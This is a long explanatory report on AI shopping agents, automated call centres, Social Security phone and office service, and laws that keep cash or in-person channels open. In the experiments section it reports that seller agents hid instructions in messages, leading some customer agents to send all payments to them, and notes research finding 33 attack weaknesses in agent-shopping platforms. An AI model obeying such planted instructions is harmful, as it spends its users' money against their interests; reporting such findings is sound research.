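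So buyers no longer need a page from the shop for an ordinary order, though they often do for an unusual one. The agent gives the buyer a link to the shop's page when the interface can't collect something the shop needs, or when the buyer has to review the order herself. UCP's examples are choosing a delivery slot and extra checks on orders over $500. An agent must also show any allergy or safety warning next to the product it concerns. If the agent can't do that, it must send the buyer to the shop's page.

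Shopify gives developers the same instruction. One developer describes the result in the forum thread *Seeking guidance on `complete_checkout` for agentic commerce platform*. The interface accepted the developer's order, including the items, total and buyer's details, but did not complete it and pointed to the shop's website instead. A shop that relies on this fallback has to keep a checkout that people can use.

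Sadanani says most agent purchases work like a guest checkout, in which the shop doesn't know who the customer is until she buys, so brands struggle to apply loyalty benefits and targeted discounts. For now, a regular customer may get a better price by logging in to the website herself. UCP can link a customer's shop account to her agent, which would remove this advantage.

### OpenAI gives the checkout back

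OpenAI's first version of ACP shopping, Instant Checkout, began with American Etsy sellers. Six months later, OpenAI announced in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (24 March 2026) that merchants would instead use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrated on helping people find products. A ChatGPT user buying from a Shopify merchant now completes the purchase in the merchant's online store, which opens in a browser inside the app.

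OpenAI's explanation was that Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough. People involved in the project told Modern Retail's *Digital Marketing Redux* (2026) that it didn't drive sales. Modern Retail also cites a report in The Information that ChatGPT users were researching products without buying them there. The two explanations are compatible, because a shop has little reason to give up its own checkout for a handful of orders.

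Agent interfaces also cost shops money to build. Sadanani has seen brands reformat the same catalogue six ways for different AI agents, and says shops fear building a connection that an AI company will drop six months later. He has a reason to stress this problem because Stripe sells a service that solves it, but the fear seems reasonable given OpenAI's change of plan.

OpenAI's documentation still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners after the announcement, according to TechInformed. Google has also been cautious, and describes its UCP checkout as open to selected merchants for products eligible in the United States.

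In this first trial, shops were more willing to hand over browsing than checkout. Target, Sephora, Best Buy and others now send their product data to ChatGPT, where users can compare items side by side without visiting a shop. If browsing moves there for good, shops may maintain their checkout pages but let their category pages and buying guides decline, which would most affect customers who want to decide for themselves.

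### What agents bought in November 2026

The weekend from Black Friday to Cyber Monday was the first big test of AI agents that make purchases. More than half of shoppers used AI on Black Friday, but agents placed only about one in 6,150 orders (0.016%), according to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026).

Stripe's figures measure money rather than the number of orders. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Stripe recorded $20 million in orders by agents over the weekend, after handling $40 billion in payments of all kinds a year earlier. Agents therefore accounted for roughly 0.05% of the money. Order size may explain part of the gap between the two figures. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), from the fraud-prevention company Forter, reports that agents on its network spent $218 an order, compared with $98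 for people buying directly.

Other figures are far larger because they also count purchases that people make themselves. Salesforce forecast that AI would drive $75.8 billion of $357 billion in worldwide spending during the week of the sales, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). Forter explains that such forecasts include any purchase in which AI played a part. If someone asks a chatbot which headphones are good and then buys a pair from a website, that purchase counts towards the total.

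Visits are harder to interpret because Adobe and Salesforce reported growth rates, which don't show what share of all visits agents make. Adobe found that AI traffic to American shopping sites rose 91% in a year and 1,373% in two, so it must have grown almost eightfold in the first year and less than doubled in the second. Salesforce reported a 123% rise in visits referred by AI, which covers people who click through from an assistant. The figures do suggest that AI is sending many people to pages they then read for themselves.

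Lack of trust seems to be one limit on shopping through AI agents. In survey figures from *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026), 54% of adults had used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions. Their caution has some basis. AAIF cites research from July 2026 that found 33 weaknesses in three agent-shopping platforms, and the attacks worked regardless of which AI model the agent used.

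Novelty is another limit. Stripe's head of economic research called agent buying a three-month-old technology and said people who tried it seemed to come back. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders as in the previous year's peak season, though from a tiny base. *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Ndidi Oteh, who runs the consultancy Accenture Song, put agents' share of American purchases that weekend at under 1% and thought it could reach 10% next year. Reaching 10% from one order in 6,150 would take more than 600-fold growth, about three times the rise Forter counted.

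### Agents went back to the shops' own pages

Forter reported that in the week of 7 September, 15% of agent orders on its network went through shops' ordinary pages and the rest through a protocol. By the week of 23 November, the share going through ordinary pages had risen to 80%.

Much of the change is due to Muse, a free assistant that Meta released in September. It browses a shop's website, fills in the forms and pays, much as a person would. In the last full week of November, Muse placed 53% of agent orders, and xAI's Grok, which works the same way, placed 19%. ChatGPT placed 18% through ACP, and Google's agent placed 2% through UCP.

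Forter's data covers only shops that use its service, and another popular product could reverse the trend just as quickly. But the figures are evidence against the idea that agents will naturally move to agent interfaces as agents become more common. Muse could buy from shops that had built nothing for it, while an agent that relies on a protocol can buy only from shops that support it. For now, that gives shops another reason to keep their human-readable pages.

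Shops' pages may still change. Forter advises shops to publish product data that agents can interpret and to stop challenging every automated browser. Clearer data would probably help people too, but the rest of the page could become less pleasant to read if shops care less about human visitors.

### Shops that favour agents and shops that block them

The protocol documents and these sales figures include no example of a shop that has closed its checkout to people because of agents, or one that reserves certain stock or prices for agents. This is unsurprising, because agents place so few orders that a shop serving only them would lose nearly all its customers.

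The nearest thing to an agent-only offer is a service that charges software for each request. Sadanani lists early examples of businesses charging agents for stock checks, prices, delivery quotes and holds on collection slots, though he says this isn't yet common in traditional retail. People could lose out under this model even if every web page stays open to them. If a grocer sold holds on its Saturday slots this way, agents could take them all before any person reached the booking page.

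Shops also have a reason to build agent interfaces. Fortune (2025) reported that when Instant Checkout launched, ChatGPT ranked merchants selling the same product partly by whether they offered it, along with price and availability. PPC Land argues that UCP will have a similar effect, because agents will send customers to shops that support its functions. But a shop can add an agent interface without removing its website, and Shopify's merchants had their products added to ChatGPT without doing any work.

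Many shops keep agents out, often without meaning to. AAIF describes a woman whose agent could not finish buying groceries or school supplies because websites treated it as a bot, so she had to step in. The usual obstacle is a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. A draft standard called Web Bot Auth would have agents sign their requests so that shops could tell authorised shoppers from fraudsters. Visa has helped extend it so that the agent also declares whether it is browsing or trying to pay.

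Amazon deliberately keeps agents off its site. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity (*Amazon v. Perplexity*), whose Comet browser had an agent that could log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy for her. Amazon argued that Comet disguised its agent as an ordinary browser and had no permission to access the site. Perplexity replied that a customer's agent should have the same access as the customer. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary order against Comet, but an appeals court then put the order on hold.

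The dispute is over whether an agent needs the shop's permission as well as the customer's. If shops can refuse, Amazon could admit only its own agent, and customers who preferred another would have to use the website themselves. If shops can't refuse, customers could choose an agent like Comet or Muse, and it could use any page that they can. Amazon would have reason to keep its human-readable pages in both cases.

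### Experiments with agents on both sides

Bargaining between AI agents is still too rare for sales figures to show who gets the better deal. Researchers have run a few experiments to find out.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which 100 customer agents looked for meals or home repairs among 300 business agents. The customer agents searched, messaged businesses and paid. The researchers compared the value each customer received with the best available. The strongest models came close to the best result, but only when the search tool had already found suitable businesses. Every model tended to accept the first offer it received. By the researchers' estimate, this made replying quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous to a business as offering better quality.

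Some business agents also tried to cheat, for example by hiding instructions in their messages. Some models resisted, but others sent all their payments to the cheating agents, so a customer's result depended on which model she used. The models were from 2025, and current ones may be harder to fool.

In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had Claude, its AI model, ask them what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then haggled with one another over real goods and reached 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic ran the market four times and honoured the deals from one run, in which everyone's agent used the company's strongest model. In some of the other runs, Anthropic randomly gave part of the group a weaker model. Those people made fewer deals and got worse prices, typically by a few dollars an item. They didn't seem to notice, and rated their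 deals about as fair as everyone else did.

A better agent probably makes less difference in most shopping than it does in haggling, because most shops post one price for everybody and a weak agent can read it as well as a strong one. Posted prices also protect people without agents, who can read them too. If agents made individual bargaining cheap enough for shops to drop posted prices, these people could lose that protection even while the shops' websites stayed open.

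*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents choose when they don't bargain. The researchers built a mock shopping site and randomly varied each product's position, price, rating and labels. Agents favoured cheaper and better-rated products, but price influenced some models much more than others. Position on the page also affected their choices, though the favoured positions differed between models. Most models were less likely to choose a product labelled "sponsored" and more likely to choose one the site endorsed. Small changes to a description could win a seller a substantial share of the agents' purchases.

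That last result affects people who shop for themselves, because they read the same descriptions. If sellers earn more by tailoring descriptions to one popular model, they may fill them with phrases that make the model more likely to pick their products, even if human readers learn nothing from those phrases.

None of the three experiments compared the agents with people acting without one. *Magentic Marketplace* and *Project Deal* both found that people with weaker agents can lose out, but a person bargaining for herself might do worse than a weak agent or better than a strong one. She would be slower, and in a market like Microsoft's, where the first reply usually won, a small business whose owner answered messages by hand would have lost most of its customers to faster rivals.

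### A person in an organisation of agents

A small case from software development illustrates the problem of speed. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of coding agents that make their own working rules. At first, a human could join as an ordinary member, with the same messages and records as the agents.

This was hard for the human in two ways. First, the records of task ownership, test results, approvals and active rules were kept in a form that suited software. In one run, the system logged 419 uses of a single rule about reviewing code. A newcomer had to work out what mattered, what was stuck and who was responsible for it. Second, the agents didn't wait for her, so if she asked why something was blocked, another agent might settle the matter before she had finished thinking.

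Du and colleagues then gave the human an AI agent as a secretary. In one version it helped with her work, but she could still see all the records. In the next it became her main contact. It summarised what was going on, brought her the decisions that needed her judgement, and turned her ordinary remarks into formal requests. She could still ask for the evidence behind a summary.

Four members of the research team who had not helped design the system tried both versions and found the second consistently easier to follow. Even in the second version, agents kept working while the testers were reading, and sometimes dealt with a question before the testers could answer it. Pausing the agents gave people control but limited everyone to human speed.

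The trial had only four participants, all colleagues of the designers, and Du and colleagues present it only as a set of early observations. It is useful mainly because it separates two difficulties that are easy to confuse. Better summaries can help a person understand an agent's world, but the person gets time to decide only if the others wait. Du and colleagues suggest waiting only before actions that nobody can undo, or setting a deadline for the human's answer. An insurer does something similar when it keeps a quotation open for two weeks.

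The secretary is no help, however, to somebody who wants to do without an agent.

### If agents placed nine orders in ten

At one order in 6,150, agents give a shop no reason to neglect its human customers. If agents became the majority, the effect would depend heavily on whether they ordered through the shop's ordinary web pages or through a protocol. Suppose agents place 90% of a shop's orders and people place 10% on its website. If the agents split as they did on Forter's network in late November, when 80% of their orders went through ordinary pages, 82% of all the shop's orders would depend on those pages. With the early September split, the figure would be about 24%. If all the agents used a protocol, it would be 10%.

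The number of people is the same in each case, but the checkout page is safe in the first and may fall below the closing threshold in the last. A forecast of when shops will drop their human-readable pages should therefore account for how agents buy as well as how many people use them. UCP sends difficult orders back to the shop's website, which would add a little to the page's traffic, though less and less as the interfaces improve.

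A shop's page can get many visits and still serve people badly if the shop designs its forms and prices around agents. The experiments so far can't show whether sellers would do this, because they had no human customers. A better test would put people without agents in the same market, raise the agents' share of buyers from a tenth to nine tenths, and let sellers decide at each stage how long to hold an offer open and whether to keep answering people.

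## Telephone lines and public offices under automation

Many companies and public offices already use software to answer the telephone. Their records show how much of the work the software does and whether callers who want an employee can still reach one.

### Call-centre jobs

Call centre employment has begun to shrink, though only slightly. In October 2026 Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put the worldwide total 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the workforce data company's figures, which cover 70 quarters since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight.

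The fall began in rich countries as AI chatbots rose. AI is a plausible cause, but companies were also moving enquiries to websites and jobs to cheaper countries. The Philippine outsourcing industry was still growing in August 2026, according to *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026). It added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry association's figure cited in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026).

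AI may be helping to move call-centre jobs abroad. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when software helps people work across languages. A job that disappears in Leeds may therefore reappear in Manila, and the caller still reaches a person, so national job losses can overstate how much human service has gone.

Worldwide employment isn't a good measure of the loss of human contact. Suppose a team takes 100 five-minute calls a day, and software takes over the 40 easiest. If the other 60 average just over eight minutes, the team is as busy as before, although two in five callers no longer speak to a person.

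People who sell the software expect much larger changes. Matthias Goehler of the customer service software company Zendesk predicted in *Automating Call Centers with AI*, published in Communications of the ACM, that AI would replace 80% of the staff who answer emails and chats within a year or two, and 80% of those on the telephone within three to five years. A fall of 5.3% is far smaller than he predicted, though his deadline for telephone staff hasn't passed. A few prominent companies have dismissed call-centre workers and rehired them soon afterwards.

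Chatbots' mistakes give companies one reason to keep human staff. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. Liz Miller, an analyst, expects companies to employ fewer people but to train and pay them better. That would suit callers with difficult problems, as long as the software identifies those callers and transfers them to a person.

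### Who answers Social Security's telephone

The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, publishes unusually detailed figures, and its inspector general has audited some of them. People can call the agency's national number or a local office.

Social Security's national number received about 94 million calls in the year to September 2025, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025). Software handled 37% of them and employees 35%. Callers abandoned another 25%, and 3% got a busy signal. The software's share may be too high, because until April 2025 the agency counted each answer the software gave instead of each call.

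The software mostly handles simple tasks. Its chatbot answers 74 common questions, and other automated services give the status of a claim or order a replacement Medicare card. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Doing Less with Less* cites reports that the chatbot answered the wrong question or cut people off after its launch in April 2025. The centre works with trade unions and opposes the agency's staff cuts. In the agency's survey, 87% of respondents said their problem was resolved on first contact, but the survey excluded callers who dealt only with software, so it can't show how common these failures were.

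#### What counts as waiting

The agency's headline measure is the average time callers spend on hold before an employee answers. Anyone who expects to wait more than five minutes can ask for a callback instead, and the agency then counts her wait as zero. This makes a large difference:

| Measure, September 2025 | Average time |
|---|---|
| published time to answer | 7 minutes |
| wait for callers who stayed on hold | 19 minutes |
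| wait for a callback | 62 minutes |

Over the year, 72% of the calls employees handled were callbacks. If September had the same share of callbacks, the average caller who reached an employee had waited about 50 minutes. Waiting for a callback is less tiresome than holding, but callers who accepted one got no estimate of when it would come. The agency also cancelled any callback it had not made by the end of the day, so the caller had to call again.

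The published average phone wait fell to 5.6 minutes for the year to September 2026, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). In August, the Social Security Administration (2026) had announced an average of 0.6 minutes for July, 98% below the 34 minutes it gave for fiscal year 2024. However, the 34-minute average covered only the first seven months of that year, and the agency's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* gives 27.6 minutes for the full year. The 0.6-minute figure is also ambiguous because employees may have answered almost immediately or most callers may have accepted callbacks.

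#### More software and more conversations with staff

Service did improve on a measure that callbacks don't distort in the same way. A Social Security Administration table sent to Senator Susan Collins compares the October-to-April periods of three years. From the first period to the last, the answer rate on the national number rose from 55% to 75%, although the number of calls barely changed.

| October to April | 2023–24 | 2025–26 |
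|---|---|---|
| Employees served, national number | 16.3 million | 22.9 million |
| Employees served, local office numbers | 14.7 million | 11.8 million |
| Software served, both | 6.7 million | 18.9 million |

Software handled far more callers than before, yet employees also served 12% more. This is evidence against a simple version of the erosion argument, in which every call software takes is one fewer for a person. Many callers had previously given up or found the line busy, and when software took the easy questions, employees had time for some of these callers.

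The agency also added staff to its national telephone line, where the number of available employees had fallen from about 4,670 in October 2024 to 4,050 in June 2025. In July it began assigning about 1,000 local office employees to the line each day, and the published wait fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 in a month. Waits had already fallen by more than half since January, partly because a surge of calls about a new benefits law had passed, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from software.

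Social Security in effect cut its telephone staff and then replaced them, even though it had a chatbot. But the replacements came from its local offices, where they could not serve visitors on the days they answered the national line.

### The offices that lent their staff

The Social Security Administration aimed to cut field office visits to at most 15 million in the year to September 2026, from more than 31 million the year before, according to internal documents reported in Nextgov/FCW's *Social Security wants about 15 million fewer visits in its field offices* (2025). It planned to do this by letting people do more online.

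Nearly 30 million people still came in person, in the same year that people completed 571 million online transactions, 30% more than in 2024. Most of these transactions must have been for things nobody would have made a trip for, such as checking a payment. As with Santander's branches, the growth of digital transactions was not a reliable indicator of how many people still came in.

In the October-to-April figures, the average wait fell 30%, from 29.7 minutes to 20.8, but much of the improvement came from a rise in the share of visitors with appointments, from 5% to 33%. Those with appointments waited only about six minutes. If the overall average covers both groups, visitors without an appointment waited about 31 minutes in the first period and 28 in the last, a fall of only 9%. The figures leave out the days or weeks between booking an appointment and attending it.

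Appointments suit people who can plan ahead, but they are less help to someone whose payment has stopped and who can't get through by phone to book one.

Some offices stopped seeing visitors. On 27 July 2026, the agency's website listed offices in Alabama, Michigan, Pennsylvania and West Virginia that offered help only by telephone, according to a letter published by the Office of U.S. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Union representatives said that offices in Iowa, West Virginia and Pennsylvania had been "temporarily closed" for more than a year for lack of staff. Many other temporary closures were for maintenance, and the four senators who signed the letter acknowledge that offices also closed under earlier presidents.

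The agency's commissioner had promised to keep every office open, but the agency can technically keep that promise even if an office has no visitors. Small rural offices seem most at risk, because one or two staff absences can leave nobody to run the counter.

Staff cuts, more than AI, left these offices short of people. The agency reduced its permanent staff by 15% between 2024 and April 2026, largely through resignations and early retirements that the government had encouraged. By the agency's own count, local office staff fell by 5%. The Strategic Organizing Center found that union-represented office staff fell by 9% between March 2024 and August 2025. The cuts would have strained the counters even without a chatbot. Automation may have made the cuts easier to sustain, since callers who would otherwise have heard a busy signal at least got a recorded answer.

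### Missouri's food aid line

A telephone line can also fail people badly without any AI. In *Due Process on Hold*, Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026) studied Missouri's call centres for food aid, using records from the court case *Holmes v. Knodell* that cover September 2021 to December 2023.

Applicants had to complete an interview within 30 days. Missouri sent each applicant a letter telling them to ring a call centre, rather than booking the interview itself. Many couldn't get through. Some of the plaintiffs had called ten to twenty times, and advocates had waited for hours before the line cut them off. Nearly half of Missouri's refusals were for not completing the interview, whether or not the applicant qualified for aid.

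The court ruled that this violated the applicants' right to due process. As far as Daw and colleagues know, it was the first court to find that the way a call centre operated violated due process. In Indiana, the earlier case of remote processing, staff had applied harsh rules to missing documents, but in Missouri applicants could fail because they rang at a busy time, without anyone making a decision about them.

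#### How waits grow near capacity

The main problem was too few staff, and the effect of a small shortage can be surprisingly large. Suppose one employee takes calls that last ten minutes on average, so she can handle six an hour. If calls arrive at random, vary in length in the way standard queueing models assume, and nobody hangs up, the average wait is

wait = 10 minutes × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of her time that calls take up.

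| Calls per hour | Share of her time (u) | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 4.5 | 75% | 30 minutes |
| 5.4 | 90% | 90 minutes |
| 5.7 | 95% | 190 minutes |

Going from 5.4 to 5.7 calls an hour adds less than 6% to her work but more than doubles the wait. At six calls or more, the queue keeps growing until people give up.

Waiting times also depend on the size of the team. If two employees share 10.8 calls an hour, each is busy 90% of the time, as in the third row, but callers wait about 43 minutes instead of 90 because one employee can keep answering calls while the other is on a long one. So if half of an insurer's callers switch to AI agents and the insurer halves its telephone staff, the remaining callers will wait longer, even though the number of staff per caller hasn't changed.

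#### Why one person becomes several calls

Erlang-A, the usual formula for staffing a call centre, assumes that people who hang up never ring again. That may be true of shoppers, but people who need food aid have nowhere else to apply, so they call again and add to the next queue.

Suppose a line can answer 100 calls a day and 120 new people need it each day. The table shows where the line settles, depending on how many unanswered callers try again.

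| Unanswered callers who ring again | Calls per day | Unanswered calls | People who give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 120 | 20 | 20 |
| 75% | 180 | 80 | 20 |
| 90% | 300 | 200 | 20 |

The line can help only 100 of 120 people a day, so 20 always miss out. Persistent calling changes who those 20 are and how many calls everyone has to make. It also makes the shortage look much worse than it is. A manager who sees 300 calls and 100 answers might think meeting demand is impossible, although capacity for another 20 calls a day would stop the backlog growing.

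Daw and colleagues built a fuller model of this kind, which also includes people who have to ring back with more documents or renew their aid every six months. At one of Missouri's four centres, 52 employees faced about 2,930 calls a day. The model's estimate is that only about 620 of those came from people newly seeking aid. Callers who got through had waited nearly two hours on average. The records don't identify repeat callers, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how often people try again. But the plaintiffs' accounts and the daily pattern of calls both suggest a great deal of redialling.

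This centre would need 125 employees to bring its average wait under a minute according to Erlang-A, and 194 according to the fuller model. At a much quieter centre, where waits averaged about four minutes, the estimates are 13 and 52. At another, both estimates are 58. Daw and colleagues found the largest gaps between the models at centres where Erlang-A also failed to reproduce callers' actual waits.

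Shorter calls could reduce waits with less hiring. Missouri thought it needed at least 150 more employees to get waits below two minutes, but Daw and colleagues estimate that 50 more would be enough if calls took half as long. AI could help shorten calls by answering simple questions before an interview, but it could not replace the interviewer, because federal rules reserve that work for public employees hired on merit. When a person must still do the interview, automation could make that person easier to reach.

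### When some of the callers are agents

An AI agent can keep redialling indefinitely, which could help people who can't spend the day on hold, but could also make things worse for people who make their own calls.

In the example above, suppose half of the 120 new callers get agents. People calling for themselves still try again after 75% of their unanswered calls, while agents try again after 98%. The office would end up receiving about 270 calls a day, compared with 180 when everyone made their own calls. Twenty people a day would still give up without getting through, but about 18 of them would be people without agents. Their chance of giving up would rise from one in six to nearly one in three, even though every call would have the same chance of being answered.

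This is an illustration, since none of the call-centre records separates agents from people. It also assumes that agents only redial. If they could finish some applications online, they would free the line for everyone else. An office can reduce the advantage of redialling by offering callbacks that hold a caller's place until an employee rings. Social Security's system holds that place only until the end of the day.

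AI-written submissions, which take little effort to produce, create a similar problem, and Schmitz, Hammond and Chan found that some governments have responded with obstacles. A limit on the number of submissions doesn't harm people who write their own letters and send only one, but a fee charges them for a surge in submissions that they didn't cause. An in-person identity check restores human contact, but only if the office has enough staff.

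Social Security came close to testing that last response, though for reasons unrelated to AI-written claims. It repeatedly planned and then altered identity and anti-fraud checks for people who phone. Proposals in July 2025 would have restricted what people could do by telephone, including changing an address or bank details. The Strategic Organizing Center says this would have sent an extra 5.3 million visitors a year to local offices, an increase of 17%. The agency withdrew most of the proposals. It was trying to halve office visits at about the same time, so tighter phone checks would have worked against that goal.

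If synthetic voices make telephone fraud easier, other offices will face the same conflict. A counter is a good place to check that a claimant is a real person, which gives governments a reason to keep some counters open. But an office that opens mainly for identity checks may have nobody to explain a letter or correct a mistake.

### Planning for citizens' own agents

Governments have said more about using AI themselves than about how they will deal with agents that act for the public. An Australian study is one of the few to approach the second problem. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources paid the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, to write it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, sort situations by how much common authority the agents answer to:

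- one organisation governs every agent, as when a benefits office runs both the software that answers calls and the software that checks records
- several organisations run agents under agreed rules, as in a shared marketplace
- agents meet on the open internet, with no authority over all of them

When a citizen sends her own agent to a public office, the office can set rules for its own software but usually can't inspect hers. It may not even know that software is calling. Reid and colleagues note that some systems rely on the assumption that a person is on the other side, and they treat the loss of that assumption as one of the risks to manage.

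Missouri's interview rule assumed that each applicant could make only so many calls in a day, and it was barely tolerable even then. Deadlines, queues and free appeals often depend on similar unwritten limits to human patience. Once agents remove those limits, an office has to set explicit ones, such as one open claim per person, and to enforce them it needs a reliable way to tell people apart.

Reid and colleagues list standards for agents' identities among the things still missing. Such a standard would let an office give registered agents their own queue and keep the telephone for people. It would also let an office accept only registered agents instead, because their requests would be easier to verify than those of an unknown caller.

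The study concentrates on organisations' agents and treats consumers' agents mainly as context. It makes no policy recommendations, and its publication doesn't commit the Australian government to anything. It can help an office identify which controls it could apply alone and which would need agreement with others. Whether people can still ring without an agent is a separate decision, and an office can keep that option open today by having enough staff to answer calls.

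## Laws that require a human or offline channel

Legislators can require providers to keep a human or offline channel. Several have done so for cash, bank counters and public services, mostly because websites and apps were replacing them. Their laws give some idea of which channels a legal duty can keep open, who pays for them and how providers can get around the duty.

### Cash at Swedish tills

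Since 1 July 2026, Swedish food shops and pharmacies have had to take cash wherever they have a staffed till, under *Lag om skyldighet för livsmedelsbutiker och apotek att ta emot kontant betalning* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026). The duty covers payments of up to a tenth of the price base amount, an index-linked figure in Swedish law, which comes to about 5,900 kronor this year. Nobody has to accept more than 25 coins. A shop is exempt if taking cash would make it unsafe, or so expensive to run that it could not stay open. It can also refuse cash in a single sale if it has an acceptable reason, such as a full till.

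The government's bill, Regeringen's *Åtgärder för att stärka kontanternas funktionssätt* (2026), defines a staffed till as a checkout where an employee can take payment. Shops where customers scan and pay for everything themselves are therefore exempt from the duty to accept cash. Kiosks and petrol station shops are also exempt. A grocer can avoid the duty by removing its last staffed till. A shop that has staff by day and runs on self-scanning at night apparently doesn't have to accept cash at night. The law may make going without staff slightly more attractive, since a shop without staff doesn't have to handle cash.

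A law that listed the services insurers must offer on their staffed telephone lines could have the same gap, because an insurer could escape it by letting software answer. The law would be safer if it specified what a customer must be able to do, such as complain by speaking to a person, whatever equipment the insurer uses.

No authority supervises the Swedish shops, there are no fines, and customers whose cash is refused have no right to sue. The Council on Legislation, which reviews Swedish bills, called the law unnecessary and ineffective. In 2024, 97% of grocers already took cash, and the government's investigator could not find a pharmacy that refused it. The government replied that shops would have less reason to take cash as fewer customers used it, and that a later law would cost them more. This is a reasonable argument for acting early, because keeping a cash till costs less than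 bringing one back. The law has had little to change so far, but it will be tested if cash use falls much further.

Dagens PS's *Trots ny lag* (2026) reports that one of Coop's 800 shops will stay cash-free after repeated robberies, which the law allows. Ulrika Dahlin of the grocers' trade association complained that the cost of maintaining the country's cash system could fall on a few businesses. The government expected no extra cost for shops, but several bodies it consulted found its analysis inadequate. One of them, the financial regulator, also argued that some people who depend on cash would gain more from help with digital payments.

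Other shops can still refuse cash. The main exception outside the new law is public healthcare, where a 2015 court ruling lets patients pay their charges in cash, according to the Riksbank's *Can shops refuse to accept cash?*. Damberg's opposition motion, *med anledning av prop. 2025/26:199 Åtgärder för att stärka kontanternas funktionssätt*, asked for supervision of the shops covered by the law and a study of extending the duty to accept cash to public services. Parliament called for the study, according to the Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)*.

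Sweden is much stricter with its banks. The six largest have had to provide places to withdraw cash since 2021, and places for consumers to deposit it since July 2026. No more than 0.3% of the population may live over 25 kilometres by road from the nearest place to withdraw cash, and no more than 1.22% from the nearest place to deposit it. If the banks fall short, each can be charged for every person without access. The rate is 5,000 kronor per person for an average bank and is adjusted for the bank's size.

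The Swedish government reports that the share of people living beyond these distances has fallen since 2021, even though the number of places has also fallen. The banks have in effect met the legal standard, and the duty has preserved access, but cash use has continued to decline.

### Britain's shared counters

British law also protects cash by placing duties on banks. Under legislation from June 2023, the FCA can make banks fill significant gaps in access to cash. When a bank announces a branch closure, LINK, which runs the national cash machine network, assesses whether the area needs a replacement (*Bank branches & Banking Hubs*, 2025). The FCA can delay a closure until a replacement is ready, but it can't keep the branch open indefinitely.

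The replacement is often a banking hub, a counter that customers of all the major banks can use. Which? counted 240 open hubs in 2026, with another 40 on the way, and the government wants 350 by the end of this Parliament. The average hub handles more than 150 transactions a day. The large banks pay for the hubs through a non-profit company, which also runs more than 140 deposit services, according to Cash Access UK's *Cash and banking services in the heart of your community*.

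A hub offers much less than a branch, except for cash. At the counter described in Cash Access UK's *Didcot (Oxfordshire)*, customers can pay in notes, coins and cheques, withdraw cash, check a balance, pay bills and top up their energy meters. For anything more complicated, they have to wait for the day their own bank sends someone. HSBC is due to come on Wednesdays. Lloyds will come on Mondays from spring 2027, when its local branch closes, so a Lloyds customer with a problem on a Tuesday will have to wait six days to discuss it in person. Banks with few local customers may not send anyone.

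Wilson reports that most hubs also close at weekends and that many don't offer the full range of branch services. Age UK (2026) wants the law to protect services including printed statements, opening accounts, dealing with a bereavement and letting a third party manage an account. The law currently protects none of them, because it covers only withdrawing and depositing cash. The hubs themselves depend on voluntary commitments by the banks, according to Which? (2026).

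Cash use in Britain has halved since 2019, yet just over 96% of people still live within the distance from cash services that the government considers acceptable, the same share as before. This figure, from LINK and quoted by Which?, is the best evidence that the British approach works. Access to bank branches, which had no such protection, got worse. The share of people living within three miles of a branch of a large bank fell from 87% in 2022 to 79.6% in 2025, according to HM Treasury.

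This isn't a clean test of the law, because the banks were already cooperating to protect cash before 2023, under pressure from campaigners and the government, and cash machines are cheaper to maintain than branches. But the contrast suggests that banks can keep a service within reach while its use falls sharply, if somebody measures access and can demand a replacement.

The Independent Review recommends a similar duty for in-person banking. The largest providers of current accounts would assess where services are missing and fill the gaps, under standards that the FCA would supervise. The review cites estimates that about 40% of consumers had been unable to reach a local in-person service after cuts, and that nearly one in five of those could not do the banking they needed. If both estimates are right, up to 8% of all consumers were in this second group. The review's expected start date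 for the rules is 2028, though banks could run trials in 2027.

The government has accepted the main recommendation but has not yet defined reasonable access, so it is unclear whether a counter that opens one day a week would qualify. The review's chair, Richard Lloyd, acknowledges that bank customers will ultimately bear the cost.

### Offline access to the state

Since 2014, the constitution of Schleswig-Holstein, a state in northern Germany, has given people the right to deal with public offices offline. Article 14 requires the state to provide access to its agencies and courts in person, in writing and electronically. It adds, "No one may be disadvantaged as a result of the method of access" (translation from EDRi's *German petition calls for a fundamental right*). Residents don't have to show that they can't use a computer. The article covers only bodies under the state's own authority,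 so it doesn't apply to banks or insurers.

The second sentence of the article could matter more than the first, because an office could keep its counter but make it useless by answering online applicants the same day and everyone else after three weeks. Someone who waited three weeks could argue that the office had disadvantaged her, but the courts would have to decide how much delay the article allows.

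Two Swiss cantons have a "right to an offline life". Voters in Geneva approved it in June 2023 and voters in Neuchâtel in November 2024, both by more than 90%, as part of a wider right to digital integrity. It means that state services can never become entirely digital, according to Swissinfo's *How Swiss federalism is helping the rise of a new digital right*. Geneva already had a directive requiring public services to be available both online and offline, so the vote gave existing policy a stronger legal basis. A service could avoid being entirely digital by keeping a single counter open for two hours a week, and judges will have to decide how much more the right demands.

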